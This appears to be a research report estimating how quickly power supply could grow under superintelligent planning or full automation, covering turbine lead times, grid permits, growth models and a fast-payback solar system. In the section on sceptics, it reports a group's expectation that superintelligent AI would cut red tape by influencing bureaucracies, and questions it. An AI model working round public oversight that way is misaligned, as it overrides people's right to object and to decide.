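Some steps last as long as a physical process takes. A turbine blade has to stay in the furnace until its crystals have grown, and a transformer's insulation has to dry. A second furnace doubles the number of blades made, but each blade still takes as long.

Parts probably spend much of their time in the factory waiting for the next machine, however, and that time can shrink. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait in front of a machine is proportional to

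u ÷ (1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 80% the result is 4, and at 95% it is 19. A factory that runs flat out to clear its backlog therefore takes longer over each turbine. A superintelligent scheduler would cut these waits, because they come from breakdowns and uneven deliveries that it could foresee or smooth out. It could not eliminate the conflict altogether, so a state would have to choose between the most turbines per year and the quickest single turbine.

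Tests of new designs are harder to speed up. Mitsubishi runs a new turbine for at least 8,000 hours because weaknesses in metal that stretches slowly under heat may appear only after months. Engineers already shorten such tests by running samples hotter than normal and using the results to estimate how long the metal would last at normal temperatures, and a superintelligence might do this much better. But buyers would have to trust the calculation, and a mistake could leave a whole fleet of power plants with the same flaw.

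A state can also start production before the test ends. In 2020 governments paid for Covid vaccine production while the trials were still running, accepting that they would have to throw away any vaccine that failed. Doing the same with turbines would save most of a year for each new design, at the risk of wasting a year's worth of blades, but it would not speed up established models, which don't need the test.

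### Building sites and permissions

Forethought's tenfold estimate applies much better to construction than to a foundry. Most construction work is manual, crews differ widely in speed, and sites lose weeks when parts or tradespeople arrive in the wrong order. A planner that knew where every part and person was could prevent most of these delays. It could also have crews pour foundations and lay cables while the turbine is still in the factory.

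Skilled workers would be the main shortage. American electricians usually train for four or five years, and builders of on-site power plants already struggle to find enough of them. An AI that watched novices through headset cameras could guide them through much of the simpler work under a few experts, if licensing rules allowed it. Concrete would still need about four weeks to reach its design strength. xAI's 122-day build in Memphis, the fastest recent case, relied on rented generators that arrived on trucks. A large plant that also makes steam from its exhaust heat needs far more pipework.

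Grid studies are the part of the approval process that AI could speed up most, because they are almost entirely computation. They take years mainly because operators have to redo them each time a developer withdraws a project. A superintelligence could calculate the results for every likely combination of withdrawals in advance, so each developer would know on the day it applied what a connection would cost. Far fewer developers would then need to apply just to find out the price.

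The remaining delays depend on people who can object or refuse. Federal rules give the public at least 30 days to comment on the air permit for a large new plant, opponents can go to court, and a transmission line needs the agreement of each state it crosses. Political decisions can also quickly change whether projects get approved, as when the governor of Texas paused data-center approvals in August 2026. An AI negotiator could offer landowners better terms or find a route that fewer people oppose. But even though the routes of the Texas wind-power lines met little dispute, the state took more than three years after the law to choose the builders.

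### What the sceptics argue

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the assumption behind these estimates. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and expect AI to change the economy over decades as a "normal" technology, like electricity. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks their account into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Each step depends on the ones before it and on experience from real use.

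Narayanan and Kapoor later restated the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, in a way that applies directly to power equipment. They write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints hold up the rest. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

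The newsletter piece does not discuss turbines, transformers or the grid, but its argument applies well to the connection queue. Utilities that wait three years for a transformer from a familiar supplier, when an Asian factory might deliver in one year, behave much like the air traffic authorities. The argument is weaker for foundries, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly explain why organisations are slow to change, and a turbine maker that adopted superintelligent management would not immediately have more furnaces.

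In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, Narayanan also argues that AI has to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive, and that this limits how fast it can progress (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). He would count it as evidence against his view if training in games or convincing simulations carried over to messy real work. Turbine making would be a hard test, since a blade that performs well in a simulation may still crack in service. Cotra answers that the most cautious adopters determine when the last job is automated, but the first dramatic effects could come much sooner from elsewhere.

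In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, similarly replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. For example, a hospital needed long meetings, an official decision and staff training to adopt specialised prediction software, while doctors simply began asking ChatGPT. In a study the group cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group expects superintelligent AI to help cut red tape by influencing bureaucracies. It concedes that industry has more barriers, especially when building robots and refitting factories, but does not think they are insurmountable.

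That reply works best where one eager customer or state can act alone. xAI did not wait for the cautious utilities, and a single state that waived its permits could attract much of the buildout. It works less well for turbines, because even a manufacturer willing to expand quickly depends on the same few suppliers of blades and forgings as its more cautious competitors. Relying on influence over bureaucracies is also uncomfortable, since some of their procedures exist so that neighbours can object to a plant that pollutes their air.

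Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two camps. He thinks economists should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done with greater intelligence when something else may be scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that may limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, data, predictability, human consent and physical laws.

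Amodei names energy and manufacturing among the fields that AI could improve but chooses to write about others, beginning with biology. His closest example to power equipment when he sets out these limits is nuclear power, a technology that he says works but has been held back by regulation or misplaced fear. The limits he lists also apply readily to power equipment. Crystals grow at the speed of the outside world, 8,000 hours of data on a new blade takes 8,000 hours to collect, and a transmission line needs human consent. Extra intelligence doesn't help a foundry that lacks furnaces, just as extra pilots don't help an air force that lacks planes.

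He also expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and to find ways around the obstacles over time, except for some, such as physical laws. For power equipment, this would include building new factories in the first few years and later designing equipment that avoids the parts with the longest lead times. His essay imagines the results of powerful AI over five to ten years, long enough for several rounds of factory building.

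### A range for the construction lag

The figures in the right-hand column below are judgments. They assume a large gas plant of an established design, human workers, a government that wants the plant built, and a planner willing to order everything at once and lose money if the project fails.

| Step | In 2026 | Under superintelligent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a turbine slot | About 3½ years | None, if the plant has priority |
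| Making the turbine | Up to 18 months | 8 to 12 months |
| Making the step-up transformer, at the same time | About a year, after a long queue | 4 to 6 months |
| Permits and grid studies, at the same time | One to more than three years | Under 6 months |
| Finishing and testing the plant after the turbine arrives | A year or more | 4 to 8 months |

Only the turbine and the final site work have to happen in sequence, so the lag comes to between 12 and 20 months, with 18 months as a reasonable central guess. The turbine figure is the least certain, because no maker publishes how long parts wait between machines. If they wait very little, a turbine would still take well over a year, and the total could approach two and a half years.

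This range assumes that the plant gets a turbine that would otherwise have gone to another buyer. A plant that adds to the world's supply needs extra factory capacity first, and new foundry furnaces or assembly lines would probably take one to two years even with good planning. The first additional gigawatts would arrive two to four years after the decision. Later ones would fall within the original range as long as the new factories kept pace with orders. Solar farms with batteries avoid most of this delay, and four to nine months seems achievable on open land with panels from factories that have spare capacity.

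Without the government's cooperation, permits and grid studies could still take three years or more, and a plant that already had its turbine would have to wait for them.

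## How fast could power supply double with today's technology and no human labour?

If machines did all physical and mental work, the United States could probably double its power supply in four to six years with today's technology, and double it again in two or three more. These figures come from Binder's economic model, and the first doubling could take longer if parts such as turbine blades stayed scarce. Because the economy could build its own workers, its growth would depend on how quickly its factories, mines and power plants could produce more factories, mines and power plants.

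### Forethought's estimate for robots

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates, using two methods, that fully automated factories with current technology could at first double the number of robots in about a year.

The first method compares the value factories add with the cost of their buildings and machines. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. (The note has "billions", an obvious misprint.) If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing such equipment, and complex factories take more than a year to build, so doubling would take longer. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought guesses that expert AI management would cut the doubling time by a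 factor of two to four. It therefore estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

The second method estimates the doubling time from how long a robot takes to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours at twice the speed does $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Five months is too short an estimate because the price includes only a small charge for the factory, whose cost the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every two years, each new factory would have to pay for itself in two years, and the charge would be five times as high. A robot would earn about five times its original price in those two years, so a two-year doubling looks affordable. Forethought then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would do the engineering and management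 that may account for half of a robot's cost.

Both calculations leave out electricity because Forethought sets aside resource limits. The first also counts only the manufacturers' own equipment, although the power plants and mines that supply them would have to double too. Forethought puts less weight on the second, and its appendix ends with a more cautious range of "a few years".

### The fastest growth an economy can sustain

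Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer work behind his essay, does include the power plants and mines. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record purchases among 398 industries. Other official tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. Together, the tables show what an economy needs to make more of everything it uses.

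The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. It is the largest *g* that satisfies

x − A·x − D·x = g · B·x

where *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* gives the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the equipment it has to replace each year, and *B* the equipment it needs. The left side is what remains for new equipment, and the right side is the new equipment that growth at rate *g* requires.

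A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. One industry makes machines, which both industries use as equipment, and the other generates electricity. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything. The machine makers use $10 of electricity a year to make $100 of machines.

| | Yearly output | Equipment needed per $1 of output | Equipment in use | New machines received each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
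| Machine makers | $100 | $1 | $100 | $67 |
| Power plants | $10 | $5 | $50 | $33 |

The economy adds $100 of machines a year to a stock of $150, so it grows at a rate of 0.67 a year and doubles in about twelve months. Electricity costs only a tenth as much as the machines it helps to make, but power plants make up a third of the equipment. If power plants needed twice as much equipment per dollar of output, the growth rate would fall to 0.5 and the doubling time would rise to about 17 months. If less than a third of new machines went to power plants, the machine makers would soon run short of electricity.

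Binder's calculation has the same form, but it covers hundreds of industries and replaces workers with robots and computing. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four employees. The table shows the effect of applying his adjustments one after another. In the first two columns, plants run around the clock but stop for maintenance, and in the last they never stop.

| After adding | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if plants never stop |
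|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | Under 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 15 months |

The lags in the fourth row are one month for equipment and six months for buildings. With lags of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, but without the mining adjustment, the growth rate is 0.46 a year and the economy still doubles in 18 months. Making robots and computing cost ten times as much has the same effect. This matters because estimates of how much computing a robot needs vary by a factor of thousands.

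The choice of energy source has a larger effect. An economy several times today's size would use up the cheap oil, and Binder expects it to electrify. Replacing fossil fuels with electricity throughout industry would raise electricity demand by 42%. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the power and 0.45 if solar panels with four-hour batteries do, compared with 0.79 for today's mix of sources. The solar figure is too high because four hours of storage does not last a night, as Binder has acknowledged. The time panels take to generate the energy used to make them also limits how fast a solar economy can grow, which Binder discusses in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

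Results for other rich countries are similar. With free labour and today's working hours, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. Binder found no dependable Chinese tables but expects somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour relative to equipment.

### Getting there from today's economy

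The von Neumann rate applies only to an economy whose industries are already in the right proportions, and no country's are. In an economy growing at that rate, machinery makes up 17% of output and construction almost 20%. In the United States today they make up about 1% and 5%, so the country would first have to expand the industries that build factories.

Binder starts with a simple formula for this transition. Suppose investors put a share *s* of national output into a fully automated sector each year, and the sector also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. If equipment is worth *k* years of output, total output has doubled after

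T = ln(1 + g·k ÷ s) ÷ g years

If *g* is 0.6, *k* is 3 (a rough figure for the United States) and *s* is 13% (about the share of American output that goes into buildings and equipment), the first doubling takes 4.5 years, the second 1.8 and the third 1.4. The first doubling is the slowest because the automated sector begins at nothing and at first depends on outside money. By the time total output has doubled, the new sector is as large as the whole old economy and puts all its output into growth. Cutting outside investment to 0.1% of output a year, less than a hundredth as much, lengthens the first doubling only to about 12 years.

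The full transition model divides the economy into 71 industries. A planner decides how much each existing factory should produce and where every new machine should go, and tries to move the economy as quickly as possible to the mix of industries that can grow fastest. In the basic version, consumption stays at its current level, exports and imports stay fixed, and all remaining output goes into new equipment.

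Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what fast growth needs. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest of the important industries to grow. They are already large, so there is less spare output to redirect towards them, and a power plant needs a lot of equipment per dollar of electricity sold. Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the size of the economy, since every industry uses energy.

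If new equipment worked as soon as it was ordered, utility output would double in 2.4 years with plants running around the clock, or in 4.3 years at their present hours. With plausible lags, Binder puts the round-the-clock figure at about four years. The next table shows how the doubling time changes with lags and with savings, meaning the share of output that goes into replacing and adding equipment. All figures in the table assume round-the-clock running.

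| Savings | Construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

The second doubling is faster than the first because the planner spends much of the first few years enlarging machine shops, steel mills and construction fleets. By the end of the first doubling, these are big enough to build power plants at full speed. Saving more than about 70% of output does not help further, because the machinery makers cannot expand any faster.

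Doubling in 4.3 years means energy output grows by about 17% a year. That is close to the growth of China's generating capacity in 2025, but more than twice the rate at which China's electricity use grew over the previous decade. The United States would have to add around 118 GW of steady output a year, twice China's average for that decade.

Much of this speed comes from running existing equipment around the clock, which gives a one-time early boost to output, as it did in wartime America. Salvaging old industries helps much less. Even if the planner could recover most of the value of existing buildings and machines, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner, because most of them are houses or still serve consumers. The factory conversions in *AI 2027* would therefore do little to speed up growth in the power supply, even if they helped to produce the first robots.

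The model also uses much more electricity per robot than the earlier estimate for factories and robots, which was about 4.5 kW per robot for 100 million robots. The model has about 20 million robots after four years, and its power supply has at least doubled by then or soon after, which adds 25 kW or more per robot. Much of the gap arises because each of Binder's robots replaces four workers and so runs up to four times as many machines. The modelled economy also devotes far more of its output to metals and machinery, which take a lot of energy to make. If his proportions are right, power would run short with fewer robots than the earlier figures suggest.

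### Changing how factories make things

The results so far assume that factories use the methods recorded in the 2017 tables, with robots replacing the workers. But firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and loans were cheap. The third part of the series examines how much faster the economy could grow using existing methods that suit cheap labour.

With more detailed construction lags, cut to the fastest times anyone has achieved, the growth rate starts at 0.68. Removing what exists only for human workers raises it to 0.88. Most of this gain comes from offices, and some from items such as driver's cabs and payroll services. Binder is most confident about this step. Three less certain changes follow:

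- Average factories adopt part of what makes the best ones more productive. The gain is modest, because much of the gap between factories reflects location, pricing or errors in the data.
- Factories build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, since it will be a tiny part of the stock for most of its life.
- Factories use more robots and fewer specialised machines, as they would if human workers cost about 8% of what they do now.

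All four changes together raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41, which would double power supply in about six months. The upper figure relies on an AI system's guesses at how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become, and Binder says these guesses are not based on measurements.

The growth rate Binder calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947, because factories replaced workers with machines and now need more equipment for each dollar of output. If the planner can choose the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 for each of 97 comparable goods, and also makes most of the changes above, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

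These gains probably help power supply less than they help the economy as a whole. A power line's conductors must be sized for the current they carry, so a cheaper design saves little, and Binder estimates that power structures are among the items with the least room for savings. Older generating methods needed less equipment, but plants from the 1940s burned far more fuel per unit of electricity. Binder did not recalculate the effect of fuel shortages for the new mix of methods.

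Construction lags also cancel more of the gain from more productive equipment as growth speeds up. Suppose all equipment took 18 months to arrive, which is the central estimate for a gas plant under superintelligent direction. If equipment became 60% more productive, the growth rate without lags would rise from 0.79 to 1.28 per year. Under the simple lag formula from the start of the report, the actual rate would rise only from 0.42 to 0.56, and the doubling time would fall from 20 months to 15. Most equipment would arrive sooner than a gas plant, so this example overstates the loss.

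### Scarce parts hidden in large industries

A model with 71 industries cannot show a shortage of a single part because it groups gas turbines with tractors and machine tools, transformers with refrigerators, and electrical steel with all other metals. Suppose machinery output is $100, including $2 of turbines, and the planner needs $12 of turbines. In the model, machinery output rises by 10%, but turbine factories would have to raise their output sixfold because tractor factories cannot cast turbine blades.

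Gas turbine production could seriously limit how fast power supply doubles. Doubling American electricity output requires about 506 GW more steady power. If gas plants supplied half of that, they would need 190 to 280 GW of turbines, depending on how many plants also used their exhaust to make steam. Delivering those turbines over three years would take 60 to 90 GW a year, about as much as all the world's turbine factories can produce now. The model holds trade fixed, so American factories would have to make them.

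Binder deliberately counts only the time needed to make each item, such as three months for a power transformer, and attributes the years of waiting to a long queue of orders. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for some time, because its transformer factories would have grown along with everything else. It is much less reasonable for the first doubling, which begins with the queues of 2026.

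Once growth is under way, equipment that takes a long time to arrive slows it only slightly if it is a small part of the total. Suppose turbines and large transformers are 2% of all equipment and take three years to arrive, while everything else arrives at once, in an economy that would otherwise grow at 0.6 a year. The economy has to order them for the size it will be in three years, so it pays for about five times as many as it needs today. Its growth rate falls only from 0.6 to 0.55, and its doubling time rises from about 14 months to 15. But if nobody places those orders three years early, the rest of the economy has to wait for the equipment.

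Binder, who posts as djbinder, had a similar exchange with a reader about computer chips. The reader thought that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main obstacle to fast growth, though probably not one that would prevent it. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to matter much, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry further in advance. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a shortage hidden inside a larger industry. The reader was not persuaded, and suggested that chips might become the obstacle after the fourth doubling if not at the first.

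*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives two reasons why chip production may be hard to speed up. Advanced factories need a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. Thousands of production steps also interact in ways that engineers do not fully understand, so even a perfect AI analyst would have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail. Turbine blades raise similar problems, but turbines, unlike advanced chips, have substitutes. If they stay scarce, builders can use piston engines, solar panels or nuclear plants, though growth would be somewhat slower.

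A scarce part is therefore most likely to lengthen the first doubling, when the factories that make it have to grow many times over while the rest of the economy has only begun to expand. Robots might build new foundries faster than people could, but the metal would still take as long to cool.

### Can the economy really do without people?

The growth rates also assume that machines can do every job involved in making goods and power. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold (just over four doublings) before labour ran short. He expects that machines would have learned the remaining tasks by then.

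The argument works well for tasks that people can learn quickly. In power equipment, the last tasks might be the hardest ones, such as winding the coils of a large transformer, which takes new crews years to learn. Twentyfold growth would also need twenty times as many coil winders, so the shortage could appear long before the fourth doubling. But years of video of skilled crews at work might give robots what they need to learn these tasks.

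The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of advanced AI and found that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then copy themselves. Automating research alone might not have that effect. This supports the general idea behind Binder's work but does not confirm his four-year figure for electricity.

### Who would want to grow this fast?

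Even a country that could automate everything would grow this fast only if it chose to. The model assumes that permits cause no delays, that no competitor refuses to sell the country steel, and that people save at least half of what the country produces. Americans now consume about four-fifths of their output. In the model, utilities still double in under six years at a savings rate of 20%, but only if new equipment arrives without delay.

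Binder expects competition to push savings up. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. One reader doubted that people would want so many goods, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that an arms race has no natural limit. A state could also build power plants and factories for its own purposes, whatever consumers wanted.

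Binder argues that if governments forbade such growth, it would move elsewhere. If one American state banned robots, the factories would go to another, and if the United States refused them, China might accept them. This argument is more convincing for factories than for long transmission lines, which any state on the route can block. A country that wanted to grow this fast would have to settle disputes over routes in advance, as Texas did for its wind lines, or put the power plants beside the factories.

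The assumption of fixed trade is also unrealistic, and it could make the model's growth estimate too low or too high. One country expanding alone could import Chinese solar panels and grow faster than the model allows. If many countries expanded at once, the United States, which already imports most of its power transformers, could not count on buying more and would have to build most of the missing factories itself.

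A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism of the essay, which is titled *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, but less so of the series. In the series, Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

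## Could power equipment redesigned for speed remove the limit?

Equipment redesigned for speed could probably stop power supply from being the main limit on an automated economy, but nobody has built it yet. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system that could in principle double in size every 16 days. He starts from the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as its construction used.

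### How energy payback limits growth

Suppose an economy gets all its energy from solar farms, and each farm takes *T* years to produce the energy that went into building it. Even if the economy spends all its energy on new farms, its growth rate cannot exceed

g = 1 ÷ T

With a payback time of two years, the limit is 0.5 a year, or a doubling in about 17 months. The doubling takes less than two years because each new farm starts helping to build others as soon as it opens.

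Slower growth uses a share *g × T* of the solar farms' output, where *g* is the annual growth rate and *T* is the number of years a farm takes to generate the energy used to build it. China's solar capacity grew by 35% in 2025. If its panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, building the new ones used about a third as much energy as the existing ones produced.

The physicist Joshua Pearce applied this reasoning to nuclear power. *Nuclear cannibals* (2008), a news report on his work, reports his argument that in a rapid expansion each new plant would use up the energy that earlier plants produced. He counted the energy needed to build the plant and to mine and process uranium, which takes more energy as the ore gets poorer. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) gives the general rule that a growing clean-energy industry cuts emissions only if it grows more slowly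 than the inverse of its payback time. An industry with a five-year payback that grows by 20% a year has no surplus energy to supply to others.

Pearce put the limit for American nuclear power at about 10% growth a year, which implies an energy payback time of ten years. In Binder's model, a nuclear-powered economy grows at 0.50 a year, which is possible only if the energy payback time of reactors is under two years. Part of the gap may come from uranium enrichment, since American enrichment plants in 2008 used far more electricity than modern centrifuges do.

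An industry can exceed Pearce's limit for a while if it uses energy from older power plants, as solar manufacturers that run on Chinese coal power do now. An economy that runs entirely on the new source has no older plants to draw on, so it cannot exceed the limit even temporarily.

### The limit with present solar panels

Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, the time the industry takes to produce enough of its own product to replace its equipment. The figures below assume that robots do the work, that factories run around the clock except for maintenance, and that nobody builds equipment needed only by human workers. They leave out construction lags.

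| | Today's mix of fuels | All-electric economy on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback of power generation | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Payback of oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback of machine tool making | 29 days | 29 days |
| Fastest growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year, doubling in 7 months | 0.48 a year, doubling in 17 months |

Power generation has a payback time of only a month today partly because the calculation counts only the electricity used to build a power plant. Coal, oil and gas supply most of the heat used to make its steel and cement. If solar electricity has to replace those fuels too, the payback time rises to 1.57 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. An economy that runs on present solar panels therefore cannot double in less than 13 months, however capable its robots are. In his essay, Binder estimates that an economy that gives up fossil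 fuels would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs.

The limit also matters for a single country that wants to double its power supply. For the United States, doing that with present solar panels would take as much electricity as its power plants now generate in 1.57 years, or almost 40% of their output if spread over four years.

Published studies of real solar plants, which add up the energy used to make each material, broadly agree with Binder's figure. He finds that they put the payback time of present-day energy sources at around a year. Most of these studies credit a panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. That fuel contains two to three times as much energy as the electricity, so this method gives a shorter payback time. Binder counts only the electricity, because an all-electric economy would have no fuel to save.

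Making energy free would raise the growth rate of today's economy from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and similar industries would then limit growth. A perfect power system could therefore roughly triple the growth rate of a solar economy, but it couldn't produce doublings in weeks unless other industries changed too.

### A solar farm designed to last one year

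Making materials more efficiently would not shorten the payback time much, because the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires to turn ore into metal. Using less material would shorten it more. Most of the mass in today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors, and a fast-growing economy does not need them to last that long.

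Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Machines would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs sunlight so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough. One layer captures visible light and the other near-infrared light. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so the panel alone generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

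A converter in the middle of each hectare of panels raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. It runs at 2,000 cycles a second, compared with 60 on the American grid, so its transformer core can be much smaller. By Binder's figures, it weighs about 300 kilograms. The design avoids large power transformers and their grain-oriented steel, and factories could make the converters in bulk.

The parts list includes no equipment to lower the voltage at the far end of the line. If this required a second set of similar converters, the payback time would rise by about half a day.

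After a reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* objected to the four-hour batteries in Binder's earlier model, Binder pointed to this design, which uses iron-air batteries large enough to last the night. These batteries charge by turning iron ore into metal and discharge by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but take far less energy to make per unit of storage.

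The table converts Binder's energy figures into days of payback for the system with batteries.

| Distance to the factories | Panels | Cables, converters and line | Batteries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 days | 0.8 days | 1.9 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km | 1.8 days | 6.6 days | 2.0 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 2.3 days | 23.8 days | 2.2 days | 28.4 days |

With a 1,000 km transmission line, the energy payback time is about a fiftieth of that of present solar power. Most of it comes from the line, so a builder in a hurry would put the factories beside the panels. Without batteries, the payback time rises to 12.3 days, because the line has to carry the whole midday peak and needs about two and a half times as much conductor. Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but he considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread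 over many parts.

### Adding delays and factories

Energy that goes into a panel produces nothing until the panel is in the field. With a lag of *L* between using the energy and getting power, the growth rate has to satisfy

g = (1 ÷ T) · e^(−gL)

This is the formula from the start of the report, with 1 ÷ *T* as the growth rate without a lag. For the 1,000 km system without batteries, *T* is 12.3 days and the average lag is 2.1 days. Without the lag, the growth limit would be 365 ÷ 12.3, or about 30 a year. The lag lowers it to about 26 a year, because at that rate the lag factor is about 0.86, and 0.86 × 30 is about 26. This raises the doubling time from 8.5 days to about 10.

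The lag is so short because Binder assumes that all the factories are side by side and pass materials on without waiting. About two-thirds of the energy is used only a day or two before first power, including the wait for the next sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but those metals account for little of the energy.

The factories also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has little time to spread that energy over their output. If an economy grows at rate *g*, the average age of its machines is 1 ÷ *g*, or only 20 days at a growth rate of 0.05 a day. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell, which takes about as much energy to build as 16 days of its output contains. In an economy whose machines average 19 days old, building the cells nearly doubles the energy needed to produce the aluminium.

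Binder adds this up for 36 manufacturing steps. For the 1,000 km system with batteries, the payback time becomes

T = 10.4 + 154 · g

with *T* in days and *g* per day. Since *g* cannot exceed 1 ÷ *T*, the fastest possible growth is 0.054 a day, or 20 a year. At that rate the payback time is almost 19 days and the system doubles in 13. Including the time to build the factories and pass materials between them lengthens the doubling to 16 days. Smelting aluminium and making towers for the line account for about half of the extra energy.

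The building times are the least believable figures in this calculation. Binder had Claude, an AI model, estimate them at two to three weeks for most factories and up to five weeks for an aluminium smelter. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* cites as current best practice for a large plant. The next table uses the lag formula to show what happens if everything takes much longer. It leaves out the energy needed to build the factories, which matters less when growth is slower.

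| Lag | Doubling time, present solar | Doubling time, Binder's system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 7 days |
| 2.4 days, Binder's estimate | 13 months | 9 days |
| 6 months | 17 months | 2 months |
| 18 months | 23 months | A little over 4 months |

If every part of the energy system took a year and a half to start producing, the system could still double in a little over four months. With a lag that long, cutting the payback time to a fiftieth makes growth only about five times faster. Even so, the energy system could grow faster than the rest of today's economy could with free energy, so other industries would then be the limit.

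Binder also ran the calculation with the equipment that today's industries use, to check how much the result depends on his light factories. Without lags, the system then doubled in 32 days. He doubts that mining or smelting would slow the economy much, but thinks vehicles, robots and computer chips might, because their supply chains are longer and harder to estimate from physics.

### Land and scarce elements

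Each gigawatt of steady power would need about 15 square miles of film. Doubling American electricity output this way would cover about 7,400 square miles, roughly the land area of New Jersey, even with no gaps between the panels. That is a lot of land to acquire in a few months, though much less than American farms use.

Scarce elements would matter once the world's present 3.5 TW had doubled a few times. The table shows each element's known reserves, from Binder's figures, divided by the amount his system uses.

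| Element | Where the system uses it | Output when known reserves run out | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Perovskite layers | About 60 TW | 4 |
| Iodine | Perovskite layers | About 70 TW | 4 |
| Tin | Electrical contacts and perovskite | About 480 TW | 7 |
| Nickel | Mostly batteries | About 540 TW | 7 |
| Copper | Cables and converters | About 1,100 TW | 8 |

Reserves are what miners can profitably extract now, so they grow when prices rise. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing a perovskite without caesium. His figures suggest that about 1,700 TW of panels would use up all known copper resources, including those too expensive to mine today. Those panels would cover little more than a quarter of the world's land, although he writes that copper would run short only once panels covered most of it. Aluminium could replace much of the copper.

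The speed of mining could cause problems much earlier. Doubling American output would take about 46,000 tonnes of iodine, more than the world now produces in a year. Mines and processing plants would have to expand before the first doubling, while the robots and machinery to build them were still scarce.

The reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* who objected to the four-hour batteries also estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Ordinary solar panels use silver, but Binder's list of parts contains neither metal. The chips that control the equipment might need a little gold.

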